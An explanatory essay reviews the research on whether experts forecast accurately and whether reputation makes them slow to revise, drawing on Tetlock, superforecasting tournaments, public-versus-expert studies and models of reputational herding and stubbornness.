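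Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, his term for resolution. They were badly overconfident. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they were sure would happen did not, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with the journalist Dan Gardner.

Tetlock also compared the experts with several rivals. The average expert narrowly beat the most famous one, a rule that gives every answer the same probability, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee. However, a rule that predicted more of the same narrowly beat the average expert. This may be partly because people expect more change in the short term than actually occurs, as Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Formal statistical models beat everyone, and psychology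 undergraduates at Berkeley came last, well behind the experts.

Deep knowledge of a subject added little to forecasting accuracy. Specialists on a region were not significantly more reliable in forecasting it than other experts. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's view that contributors to top journals read new situations no better than attentive newspaper readers. Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), describe the predictive value of doctorates, tenured chairs and Nobel prizes as "not zero but it is disconcertingly close to zero".

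### Did the chimpanzee win?

The average expert in the study did slightly better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, and even a worse score than the chimpanzee's would not have shown that experts know nothing. Many people know the study only through this joke about the chimpanzee. In Wired, the journalist Jonah Lehrer wrote that the chimp would have beaten "the vast majority of professionals". Buturovic (2010), in *Putting political experts to the test*, went further and argued that the results suggest technocracy is worse than putting the chimps in charge of policy.

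The reason is that the chimpanzee is never overconfident. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to her favourite answer and 10% to each of the others, and her favourite is right half the time. A dart would hit the right answer only a third of the time, so she clearly knows something. To score her, take the Brier score for each of the three answers and average them:

- When her favourite is right, she scores (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.02.
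- When it is wrong, she scores (0.8² + 0.9² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.49.
- Her average is about 0.25.

The chimpanzee beats her because it gives each answer a probability of one third and always scores 0.22. She would have won with a score of 0.21 if she had said 50%, 25% and 25%. An expert who scores close to the chimpanzee can therefore know a good deal but be too confident for the score to show it. This expert is still much more useful than random guessing to a minister who needs to know which outcome is most likely.

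### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, an economist whose own research defends experts against public opinion, admired Tetlock's book but thought it underrated experts. Tetlock's questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test, and in Econlib (2005) Caplan pointed out that "dumb" meant dumb in the opinion of experts in the field. This excluded questions on which they had reached a solid consensus and left only hard or disputed ones. In Econlib (2007), he added that Tetlock had also helped the chimpanzee, which stood for random guessing, by dividing the possible answers into reasonable categories. Collins gives the example of growth of one million per cent, an option nobody offered, which a random guesser would take seriously but an expert would not.

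The objection matters because easy questions can reverse the result. The expert in the example scores 0.25, worse than the chimpanzee's 0.22. If one question in seven had been so easy that she got it right with near certainty, her average would have fallen to just under 0.22 and she would have beaten the chimpanzee. Whether experts beat chance in such a study depends partly on how many easy questions the researcher includes.

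Caplan's point about easy questions does much less to defend experts against the comparison with a rule that predicts more of the same. Collins argues that this rule is the proper standard, and it was tested on the same questions as the experts. Easy questions would have improved its score too, since it would also predict that "growth will not be a million per cent". Advisers also spend much of their time on disputed questions, where Tetlock found them weak. Caplan's point matters most when politicians want to ignore something that nearly all experts accept. His example was protectionism, and a poor record on disputed forecasts is no reason to doubt economists about the effects of tariffs.

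Caplan also complained that Tetlock had done too little to stop demagogues from misusing the results. The only laymen in the study were elite undergraduates, and they did far worse than the experts. The complaint looked prescient in 2016, when Michael Gove, a leading Brexit campaigner, cited the book as grounds for doubting the experts who opposed leaving the EU. Tetlock has largely accepted this part of the criticism. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called Gove's use of the book "a somewhat dangerous misreading" and said that the preface to the new edition was largely about how to be sceptical without ignoring experts altogether. He has not withdrawn the finding itself. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the book's main result was that experts were overconfident, and that events they thought 90% likely happened about 70% of the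 time. Caplan agrees that experts are overconfident on controversial questions.

### Thinking style and fame

Tetlock's better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications, ideology or access to secret information. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called those who applied one big idea to everything hedgehogs and those who drew on many ideas foxes. Hedgehogs could be free-market libertarians or socialists. They kept their analysis simple, used words like "certain" and "impossible" more often, and piled up reasons for one side, while foxes often said "however". Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat a rule that predicted more of the same, while hedgehogs lost to both.

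Collins reports that the foxes did better on resolution as well as on calibration. Hedging cannot produce resolution, so hedging alone cannot explain their advantage.

The foxes' weakness was that they could imagine a way for almost anything to happen, so they overestimated the probability of detailed scenarios. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, then split the question into scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The experts' probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question, but for the scenarios they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. After the foxes scaled their answers back to a total of 1, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. Governments commonly use scenario planning to counter narrow thinking, but in this exercise it reduced the accuracy of the forecasters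 who least needed that help.

Hedgehogs' errors also matter less in groups. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A panel of hedgehogs who disagree with one another may therefore serve a government well, but relying on a single hedgehog is much riskier.

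CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reported that the better known Tetlock's experts were, the worse their forecasts were. Tetlock attributes this to broadcasters wanting a confident story. In his example, a producer is choosing between a guest who is sure that Saudi Arabia faces a fundamentalist coup and one who lists forces on both sides and expects little to change. The producer invites the first, even though the second is usually the better forecaster.

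If that is right, television selects people who are already overconfident and doesn't necessarily make anyone worse. Fame may also teach experts to overclaim. Tetlock could not make experts famous at random, so his study cannot separate the two explanations. The experts filled in his forms anonymously, which is slight evidence that the famous ones weren't simply performing for an audience. The finding concerns fame in the media, so it is little evidence about someone like a finance ministry's chief economist, who may be highly regarded by officials but never appear on television.

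### Experts against the public

Later researchers have compared experts with larger and more varied groups than Berkeley undergraduates. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people did a simple, tedious task under 18 conditions that differed by about a paragraph of instructions. Some people earned more for each point they scored, while others read a message comparing them with their peers. The researchers showed 208 academic economists and psychologists the results of three conditions and asked them to forecast average effort in the other 15. They asked doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and online workers to do the same.

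The academics predicted the size of the results more accurately than every group except the doctoral students. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate, business students clearly less accurate, and online workers much less accurate. But the academics had no advantage when DellaVigna and Pope looked only at whether people put the conditions in the right order. The correlation between an individual's ranking and the true one averaged about 0.4 in every group. When each group's forecasts were pooled, the correlation was 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the academics. The online workers had misjudged how hard people would work in general, which shifted all their forecasts up or down together without changing the order.

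The relevant measure of accuracy depends on the decision. An official choosing between two versions of a letter to taxpayers needs to know only which will work better, and on this evidence she could ask almost anyone. If she must also budget for the extra revenue, she needs an accurate forecast of how much the letter will raise.

A German study dealt more directly with policy, and its results were more favourable to experts. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked people whether public spending on schools should rise. One group received no information, another was told what the state already spent per pupil, and a third could click a link to find out. The researchers then asked 127 economics professors and 1,024 members of the public to guess how many people in each group had favoured an increase.

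| Share favouring higher spending | Actual | Professors' guess | Public's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could click to find out | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors' guesses were closer than the public's in every row. Telling people the figure cut support by 18 points, while the professors' guesses implied a cut of 16 and the public's a cut of 6. Offering a link cut support by 5 points, while the professors' guesses implied a cut of 12 and the public's a cut of 7. The professors correctly predicted that telling people the figure would have the larger effect, whereas the public's guesses implied that offering a link would have a slightly larger one. Grewenig and colleagues conclude that experts predicted the effects of both treatments more accurately, but their data support this only for telling people the figure.

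Members of the public also corrected their errors only slightly when given relevant evidence. The researchers told some people that 78% had favoured more spending in a similar survey the year before, which was almost exactly the right answer for the first group. Their average guess rose only from 47% to 53%.

Experts also forecast the COVID-19 pandemic better than the public did. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public for four forecasts about COVID-19 up to the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each forecast, people gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so a well-calibrated forecaster's ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained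 1.8 on average, and the experts greatly underestimated the pandemic. Members of the public were less accurate and more overconfident than the experts, even the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test.

Experts do not always forecast better than the public or simple statistical rules. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts*, teams of social scientists predicted a year of monthly trends in areas such as political polarisation and well-being. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as a historical mean, or than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. Combining the public's forecasts may have given them an advantage, since combined forecasts are usually more accurate than individual ones. In *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which covers 53,298 forecasts of research results, academics were only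 slightly more accurate than other people.

Pooling has the same effect on forecasts of the American economy. Meyer and colleagues compared finance chiefs' growth forecasts with those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Individual finance chiefs made larger errors than individual professionals and disagreed with one another about three times as much, yet their average forecast was about as accurate as the professionals' average. A government would do better to ask a professional about growth if it can consult only one person, but it loses little by surveying hundreds of executives instead of professionals.

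### Senior experts against junior ones

In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, more senior academics did not make better forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and academics with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Having written a paper on the kind of incentive in question made no difference, nor did experience with the online workers who took part. Doctoral students were at least as accurate as the faculty. The academics had predicted beforehand that highly cited colleagues would be significantly more accurate and doctoral students less so.

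These academics were a select group, recruited from the participants at behavioural science conferences. When everyone in a sample has passed the same hurdles, the remaining differences in rank may have little to do with skill. Training may still help, but the result suggests that most of the useful training comes early and that higher rank and more citations add little, at least for predicting how people respond to a paragraph of instructions.

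Evidence on specialists is mixed. The German professors who worked on education economics guessed no better than their colleagues, and DellaVigna and Vivalt also found no benefit from expertise in the relevant field. Specialists did do better in the year-long forecasts of social trends. The lead researchers, quoted in the UCLA Anderson Review, found that forecasters who had published on the topic were more accurate, but that more confident forecasters were not. This is the clearest evidence against the critics' second premise. The results may differ because someone who has published on a trend knows how much it normally moves, whereas a new experiment has no past results to learn from.

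Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts can identify the best among themselves. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as public health, biosecurity and ecology. The participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each. Everyone then privately rated their own and each other's expertise from 0 to 10, based on how well they expected each person to do on a test of five to ten factual questions about their field. They answered the questions alone, discussed their answers as a group, and answered again.

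The experts' ratings of themselves correlated closely with their peers' ratings of them (0.85), and peers generally gave higher ratings to people with more experience. But these ratings did little to predict accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy by the size of the error, so a negative correlation means that highly rated experts did better. The correlations between ratings and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

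This is weaker evidence against a link between status and accuracy than it seems, because the groups had only 13 to 25 members. With 20 people, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant, and one workshop of that size fell just short. Nine of the twelve results (six workshops, two rounds each) were negative, the direction that favours highly rated experts. Combining the workshops by a standard method that gives larger ones more weight produces a correlation of about −0.2 in each round, just short of significance. Respected experts may therefore have been slightly more accurate, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the participants' confident ratings implied.

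Discussion improved accuracy more than choosing the right expert did. In all six workshops, the experts' average accuracy rose after they talked. The group's average answer was then about as good as, or better than, that of its most highly regarded member, who narrowly beat it in one workshop. DellaVigna and Pope found an even larger benefit from averaging. The mean of the academics' forecasts missed by 5% of the average score, against 8% for a typical individual, and was more accurate than 96% of the academics. Averaging just five academics' forecasts gave much of this benefit. A minister would therefore do better to average five lecturers' forecasts than to put the same effort into finding the most eminent professor.

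### Closer estimates, narrower ranges

Most of these studies measure accuracy, whereas the critics' premise is about calibration. Experts can be more accurate than other people without being better calibrated. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) showed how this happens in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. They asked students at the University of California, San Diego, and information technology professionals for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Half the questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group knew a lot about one subject and little about the other.

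People's estimates were closer to the truth on the subject they knew, which should have made their ranges contain the right answer more often. But they also gave narrower ranges on that subject, which made the ranges miss more often. These effects cancelled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a novice's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 20, and her ranges extend 15 either side of her best guess. They will contain the answer about 55% of the time. An expert's typical error is only 10, but she also halves her ranges, to 7.5 either side, so her greater accuracy doesn't raise her hit rate. If she had kept the novice's wider ranges, her hit rate would have been about 87%, close to the 90% she claimed.

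Experienced members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters show much the same pattern. Listeners are unlikely to allow for it. In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked experts and novices to predict the results, and both groups wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident. A minister who makes the same mistake will put too much trust in an expert's range instead of widening it.

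### Choosing forecasters by their record

If titles are a poor guide to accuracy, a government could choose people whose past forecasts came true. The largest test of this idea was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for about 500 questions on world events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so the tournament had the same lack of easy questions that Caplan had complained about.

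Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they named the top 2% of their volunteers superforecasters, whatever their credentials. Some people will always rank near the top by luck, so the test of skill was whether they stayed there. Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected if the ranking were pure luck.

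It is less clear that superforecasters beat experts. 80,000 Hours credits the Good Judgment Project with beating thousands of intelligence staff who had access to classified information. However, that contest compared the project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market for the analysts, so the method may explain some of the win. Tetlock's earlier study doesn't settle the question either because, as *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out, it included no amateurs with a proven record. Famous pundits have little reason to provide better evidence by competing. According to Tetlock and Gardner in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, everyone expects them to win, so the best they can hope for is to keep the reputation they already have.

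DellaVigna and Pope compared selected amateurs with academics on the same questions. They used effort, confidence and accuracy on some of the forecasts to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. On the remaining forecasts, this group beat the academics by 15%. The same method was much less effective at separating good academic forecasters from bad ones. This makes sense if academics differ less in skill than amateurs, who include both very good and very bad forecasters. Tracking accuracy may therefore be more useful for finding talented forecasters outside the usual pool of experts than for ranking academics.

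The most direct comparison of forecasting records with credentials was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. After months of forecasting and trying to persuade one another, the median expert still gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

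Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but participants also answered shorter-range questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's 2025 follow-up, found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the superforecasters and the experts. Both groups underestimated progress in artificial intelligence, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Accuracy on the short-range questions was not related to estimates of long-run risk, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

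A good forecasting record is therefore most informative about similar questions. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that calibration training carries over only modestly from one subject to another, and that people should practise on judgments close to the ones they care about. For a finance ministry, a forecaster's record on growth and tax revenue is a better guide than her record on elections and ceasefires.

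### When experience builds skill

Experience can still help in some settings. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about experts, tried to work out when to trust them. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. The two psychologists agreed that the environment must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and that the expert must have had a long time to learn them, with prompt and clear feedback.

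A fire commander meets both conditions, because burning buildings behave in fairly regular ways and he soon sees whether he was right, while a political forecaster looking five years ahead meets neither. The lack of regularity in share prices helps to explain why finance chiefs remain overconfident about them despite feedback. Past returns contain few reliable cues to future ones, so experience can teach finance chiefs little about predicting them. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can feel just as sure of a judgment when the conditions are missing, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

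They added that the same person can have skill at some parts of a job and none at others. An official with thirty years in a finance ministry has seen dozens of budgets pass or fail, and probably knows which taxes will provoke a revolt, but she has seen perhaps three or four recessions, each with a different cause. A minister who has learned to trust her on budgets will find it natural to trust her on recessions, and she may well feel equally sure of both.

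## How a reputation affects willingness to revise

According to the critics' third premise, an experienced official whom a minister has learned to trust will be slower than an unknown colleague to revise a forecast that is starting to go wrong, because she has a reputation to protect. She might stand firm because she expects to lose the minister's respect if she reverses herself, or because she sincerely believes she is still right. A government can change her incentives, but she will respond to them only in the first case.

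### The temptation to stand firm

An invented example shows where the incentive comes from. Half the experts in a field are able and get a first forecast right 90% of the time, while the other half get it right 60% of the time. The minister cannot tell which kind she has. After making a forecast, each expert privately learns whether it was right and can then repeat or reverse it.

If all the experts are honest, 10 out of 100 able experts reverse, and so do 40 out of 100 less able ones. Only 10 of the 50 who reverse are able, so a minister who sees a reversal should lower her estimate of the chance that the expert is able from 50% to 20%. Of the 150 who do not reverse, 90 are able, so she should raise her estimate to 60% for an expert who does not reverse.

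An expert who learns that her forecast was wrong now gets a rating of 20% if she revises it and 60% if she repeats it. If the minister will not find out what happened for years, she has a better reputation in the meantime by repeating it. Able experts who made a mistake face the same temptation to do this as everyone else.

If no expert reverses her forecast, the minister learns nothing about who is able and rates everyone at 50%. The experts as a group gain nothing, because honesty would also have given them an average rating of 50%. But a quarter of the final forecasts are now wrong, whereas honest revision would have made them all correct. An expert who revises honestly when the others don't does badly, because the minister will still take a reversal as proof that her first forecast was wrong.

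Scoring forecasts promptly weakens the temptation to stick with the first one. If the minister learns the outcome before she decides which experts to keep, she will know the first forecast was wrong and will rate the expert at 20%, whether or not the expert reversed that forecast.

| Chance that the minister learns the outcome in time | Average rating after standing firm | Rating after reversing | Gain from standing firm |
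|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 90% | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

As scoring becomes more likely, the expert's gain from defending a forecast shrinks to nothing but never becomes a loss, so scoring alone does not give the expert a reason to revise. The expert has a reason only if the minister thinks worse of someone who defended a wrong forecast than of someone who corrected it. If she rated the defender at zero, the expert would do better to reverse whenever the chance of scoring was above two-thirds. On this reasoning, weather forecasters have little to gain from defending yesterday's forecast, while an adviser who predicts the effects of a trade treaty over ten years has a good deal to gain.

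Scoring also has to be equally prompt whatever happens. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied forecasts of events with no fixed date, such as wars and recessions, which are often scored only when the event occurs. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of a recession within two years, split equally between the two years. If a recession comes in the first year, she gets her score at once; otherwise she waits until the end of the second. If she values a score 25% more when it comes a year sooner, the Brier score rewards her for reporting about 43% instead of her honest 40%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that forecasters in a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, respond to this incentive.

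### Models of experts who care about reputation

The example leaves out colleagues, competition and the choice of what to recommend. Economists have built models that include them, and their predictions conflict.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed in a model that managers who worry about their reputation may mimic other managers' investments and ignore their own information. They assumed that able managers tend to observe the same true signals while poor ones observe random noise, so a manager who disagrees with her colleagues looks more likely to be a poor one. In a later comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding arises in the model even without this assumption, except in degenerate cases. An adviser who herds may revise her views readily, but to match her colleagues' views rather than to reflect the evidence.

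*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) comes closest to the critics' premise. It models a manager who makes investment decisions on a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information, because an able person has more reason to act boldly on what she knows. Later she becomes too conservative and will not change course in response to new information, because doing so would suggest that her earlier judgment was wrong. However, her rigidity comes from her past decisions and does not depend on her being famous.

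Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compared two kinds of reward for forecasters. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's own analysis points to 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 3%. A market that trusts her to be honest can infer the 4% from her forecast, and will later judge her by how close that 4% was to actual growth. But because she expects growth of 3%, she would like the market to think her analysis pointed to 3%, which she can achieve by forecasting 2.5%.

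Concern for reputation pulls a forecaster towards the common view. Shifting her forecast this way no longer helps her reputation once the market expects it. When everyone correctly anticipates everyone else's behaviour, the forecasts are no longer biased towards the common view, but they contain less information than honest ones would.

Contests that only the most accurate forecaster can win have the opposite effect. Many rivals will have forecast growth close to 2%, but very few will have forecast growth far from it. The forecaster therefore has a reason to forecast more than 3%. Researchers can tell the two rewards apart in data, because forecasters in a contest will tend to be too high when they forecast high and too low when they forecast low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies that find this pattern.

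Laboratory evidence gives the reputational theory some support. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani gave participants a reason to appear well informed. As the theory predicts, participants were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when the people judging them assumed they were truthful. They also behaved in two ways that the theory does not predict.

Advisers have an option that forecasters lack, which is to recommend nothing new. In the model of Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, an expert recommends either a safe policy, which reveals nothing about her judgment, or a risky one, which visibly succeeds or fails. She recommends the risky policy only if its chance of success is above

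loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure)

with gains and losses measured in reputation. Suppose that a newcomer would gain 10 points from a success and lose 10 from a failure. She needs a 50% chance of success. A celebrated expert, who has less left to gain, might gain 5 points and lose 20, so she needs an 80% chance. The result depends on the assumption that failures hurt more, relative to the benefit of successes, as reputation grows. If that is false, eminent experts could be the bolder ones. A bonus for success can also offset the caution. One worth 15 points would bring the celebrated expert's threshold back down to 50%.

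Lukyanov and Vlasova predict that senior advisers recommend risky policies less often but succeed more often when they do. If the safe option is to keep an existing policy, a mistaken policy could survive because the most respected adviser demands the most evidence before recommending a change. Nobody could see her mistake, because the alternative would never have been tried.

Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, asked whether a forecaster should see a colleague's opinion before revising her own. When new evidence contradicts her first forecast, a colleague's agreement with that forecast makes her more likely to think it will turn out right, and so to stand by it and leave the new evidence out of her report. Under certain conditions, the best rule is to show her some of the agreements and none of the disagreements.

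The rule works by making silence informative. Suppose that colleagues agree half the time, and that an organiser reveals half of the agreements and no disagreements. A forecaster who hears nothing can infer a two-in-three chance that her colleague disagreed, which encourages her to report the conflicting evidence. If the organiser also revealed disagreements, silence would no longer be evidence of disagreement.

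The benefit is small. In Lukyanov's illustration, this rule produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing the forecaster everything. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the rule can do worse than showing her nothing. In another possible outcome, the experts ignore their evidence altogether, and no feedback rule helps.

These models give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what observers see and reward. Observers who see only whether an expert changed her mind encourage rigidity. Those who compare her with her colleagues encourage copying, and those who remember only the winner encourage bold forecasts. In Lukyanov's model, a reversal can even be a good sign, because able experts follow their new evidence while less able ones sometimes cling to their first forecast. The third premise therefore needs support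 from data on how experts behave.

### Do established forecasters behave differently?

At the end of each year, Business Week used to ask economists to forecast growth, unemployment and inflation for the following year. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. His sample, described in the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models from 1971 to 1992. With every ten years of experience, an economist's growth forecast was 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus, a sizeable shift when growth is often only 2% or 3%.

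Age was probably not the cause. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, whereas the forecasts of 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names became much more unusual. Lamont argues that owners want publicity more, and that a bad prediction hurts a reputation less than a good one helps it. This is evidence that reputation affects forecasts, but the group is very small. The evidence also concerns extreme forecasts rather than slow revision, and a forecaster can hold an extreme view and drop it quickly.

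Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test with the Philadelphia Fed's data, and his results contradicted Lamont's. Stark suggested that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain the contradiction. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, because the Philadelphia Fed publishes individual forecasts without names, so a bold forecast brings the forecaster no publicity. If this is the reason, the two results support Lamont's view that forecasters behave differently when they have an audience.

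Forecasters often revise too much, which is a greater difficulty for the third premise. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (mis-)behavior*, examined 5,480 year-ahead forecasts of inflation made between 1970 and 2020. When an economist raised her forecast, inflation fell short of the new forecast by an average of 0.2 percentage points for each point she had added. A revision about four-fifths as large would have been more accurate. The pattern is common but not universal. In data covering a shorter period, forecasters of euro-area growth revised too little.

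The average forecast, by contrast, moved too little. When it rose by one point, inflation later exceeded the new forecast by 1.1 points, so the average had moved only about half as far as it should have. An invented example shows how individuals can overreact while the average underreacts. Inflation is about to rise by one point, and five economists out of ten see signs of it. Those five raise their forecasts by 1.2 points, which is too much, and the other five do nothing, so the average rises by only 0.6 points. A government that watches only the consensus may conclude that economists are stubborn, when many of them overreact.

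Reputation does not explain this behaviour well. Economists outside the financial sector revised too far by almost exactly the same amount as those inside it, although the two groups probably face different commercial pressures. Broer and Kohlhas also found that forecasters overreacted to some public information, such as the previous consensus, and underreacted to other information, such as changes in unemployment. The leading models of strategic forecasting cannot produce this mixture, but a model in which forecasters are overconfident in their own information can.

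Adam and colleagues found that the same forecasters can both overreact and be stubborn. For every variable and horizon examined, forecasters stuck too closely to their beliefs from the previous quarter. In most cases they also gave too little weight to the latest official data, even though the questionnaire printed the figures next to the answer boxes. They overreacted to the rest of their information, which Adam and colleagues interpret as private. Adam and colleagues estimate that the noise in this private information was two to five times as large as forecasters thought. Overrating private information also explains the stubbornness, because the previous quarter's beliefs rested on earlier private information that forecasters had overrated too.

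An adviser of this kind might change her forecast after a conversation with a banker but not after seeing official data that contradict it. This makes her errors harder to correct, because critics usually have to rely on public data. But Adam and colleagues described forecasters in general and did not compare eminent economists with obscure ones, so their results do not show that reputation causes this stubbornness.

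Incentives may still contribute. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts who forecast company earnings also overweight their private information on average, and do so more when it benefits them more. The analysts gave it less weight, and sometimes too little, when their forecast was less favourable to the company than the consensus. Overconfidence alone would not obviously produce that difference.

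### After a public mistake

Stock analysts provide a more direct test, because their clients can see when they have disagreed with everyone else and been wrong. Suppose that most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share this quarter, while one expects $1.10. The company then reports $0.90. All of them should lower their expectations for the rest of the year, and the analyst who said $1.10 has, if anything, the most reason to do so.

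Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, studied about 130,000 such cases between 1990 and 2008. They measured how far analysts changed their forecasts for the rest of the year after a surprise, allowing for the size of each analyst's miss. Analysts whose forecasts had been one standard deviation from the consensus in the wrong direction responded about 33% less than those whose forecasts had matched it.

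Beshears and Milkman recalculated the stubborn analysts' forecasts with the stubbornness removed and found that the forecasts would have been more accurate. This suggests that the analysts did not simply know something that others had missed. Their best response would have been to revise slightly more than analysts at the consensus did.

Beshears and Milkman also looked for a financial motive. Each year, *Institutional Investor* magazine names about 380 analysts to its "All-America" team based on a survey of clients, and team members tend to earn more. Analysts who clung to mistaken forecasts received less of this recognition, even after adjustment for their accuracy. If clients punish stubbornness, analysts who stand firm are not serving their own interests, though they may believe they are. Beshears and Milkman cite an experiment in which people judged forecasters who made extreme predictions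 to be more competent, even when the predictions failed.

The psychological explanation is that people become more committed to a decision when they feel they need to justify it. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, participants put more money into a failing project if they had chosen it themselves than if someone else had. F. David Schoorman later found something similar in a large public organisation, where supervisors who had supported hiring or promoting an employee rated that employee's work more highly than others did, and those who had opposed the decision rated it lower.

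On this evidence, experts do become stubborn after taking a public position that proves wrong. But Beshears and Milkman found no significant link between this stubbornness and years of experience. That counts against the critics' premise, at least if experience is a fair proxy for reputation. A junior adviser who has publicly made a bold forecast may be as slow to abandon it as a senior one.

### How Tetlock's experts explained their failures

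Tetlock found that political experts changed their minds too little, even though their forecasts were anonymous and they had much less reputation at stake than stock analysts.

Tetlock's standard was Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that her view of a country is right. She thinks a coup has a 20% chance if her view is right and an 80% chance if a rival view is right. If there is a coup, her confidence should fall by 30 points, to 50%. Tetlock calculated that after surprises like this, foxes, who drew on many ideas, made about 59% of the required change, while hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, made only 19%. In the example, a typical fox would still be 62% sure of her view and a typical hedgehog 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became surer of a view after seeing evidence against it.

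The forecasters had many excuses for their errors. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists several in its summary of the book, including being wrong only about the timing, coming close to being right, and bad luck. Others said they had "made the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Collins notes that forecasters who began the study believing they were good at forecasting sounded like radical sceptics about it by the end.

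Any of these excuses can be true. The Treasury, for example, did assume that Britain would start the process of leaving the EU at once. But Tetlock had two reasons to doubt the excuses as a group. Experts seldom made them for other people, and almost nobody argued that a rival deserved credit for predicting something that nearly happened. The hedgehogs also still did worse after he adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and for mistakes made out of caution.

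Experts applied the same double standard to history. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) asked professional observers of world politics about moments when events might easily have gone another way. They tended to reject the idea that events had nearly turned out differently when it threatened their preferred explanation of the past, and to accept it when they needed to defend a failed forecast. Both tendencies were stronger among those who liked simple, settled answers.

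The experts were anonymous, so a wish to protect their public standing probably explains little of this. They appear to have been protecting their opinion of themselves or their theories. Incentives such as prompt public scoring may therefore work less well on real experts than on the calculating expert in the invented example. Hindsight makes the problem worse, since many of the experts misremembered their forecasts. An expert who believes she saw an event coming sees no mistake to correct, so a written record of her probabilities is useful even if nobody else reads it.

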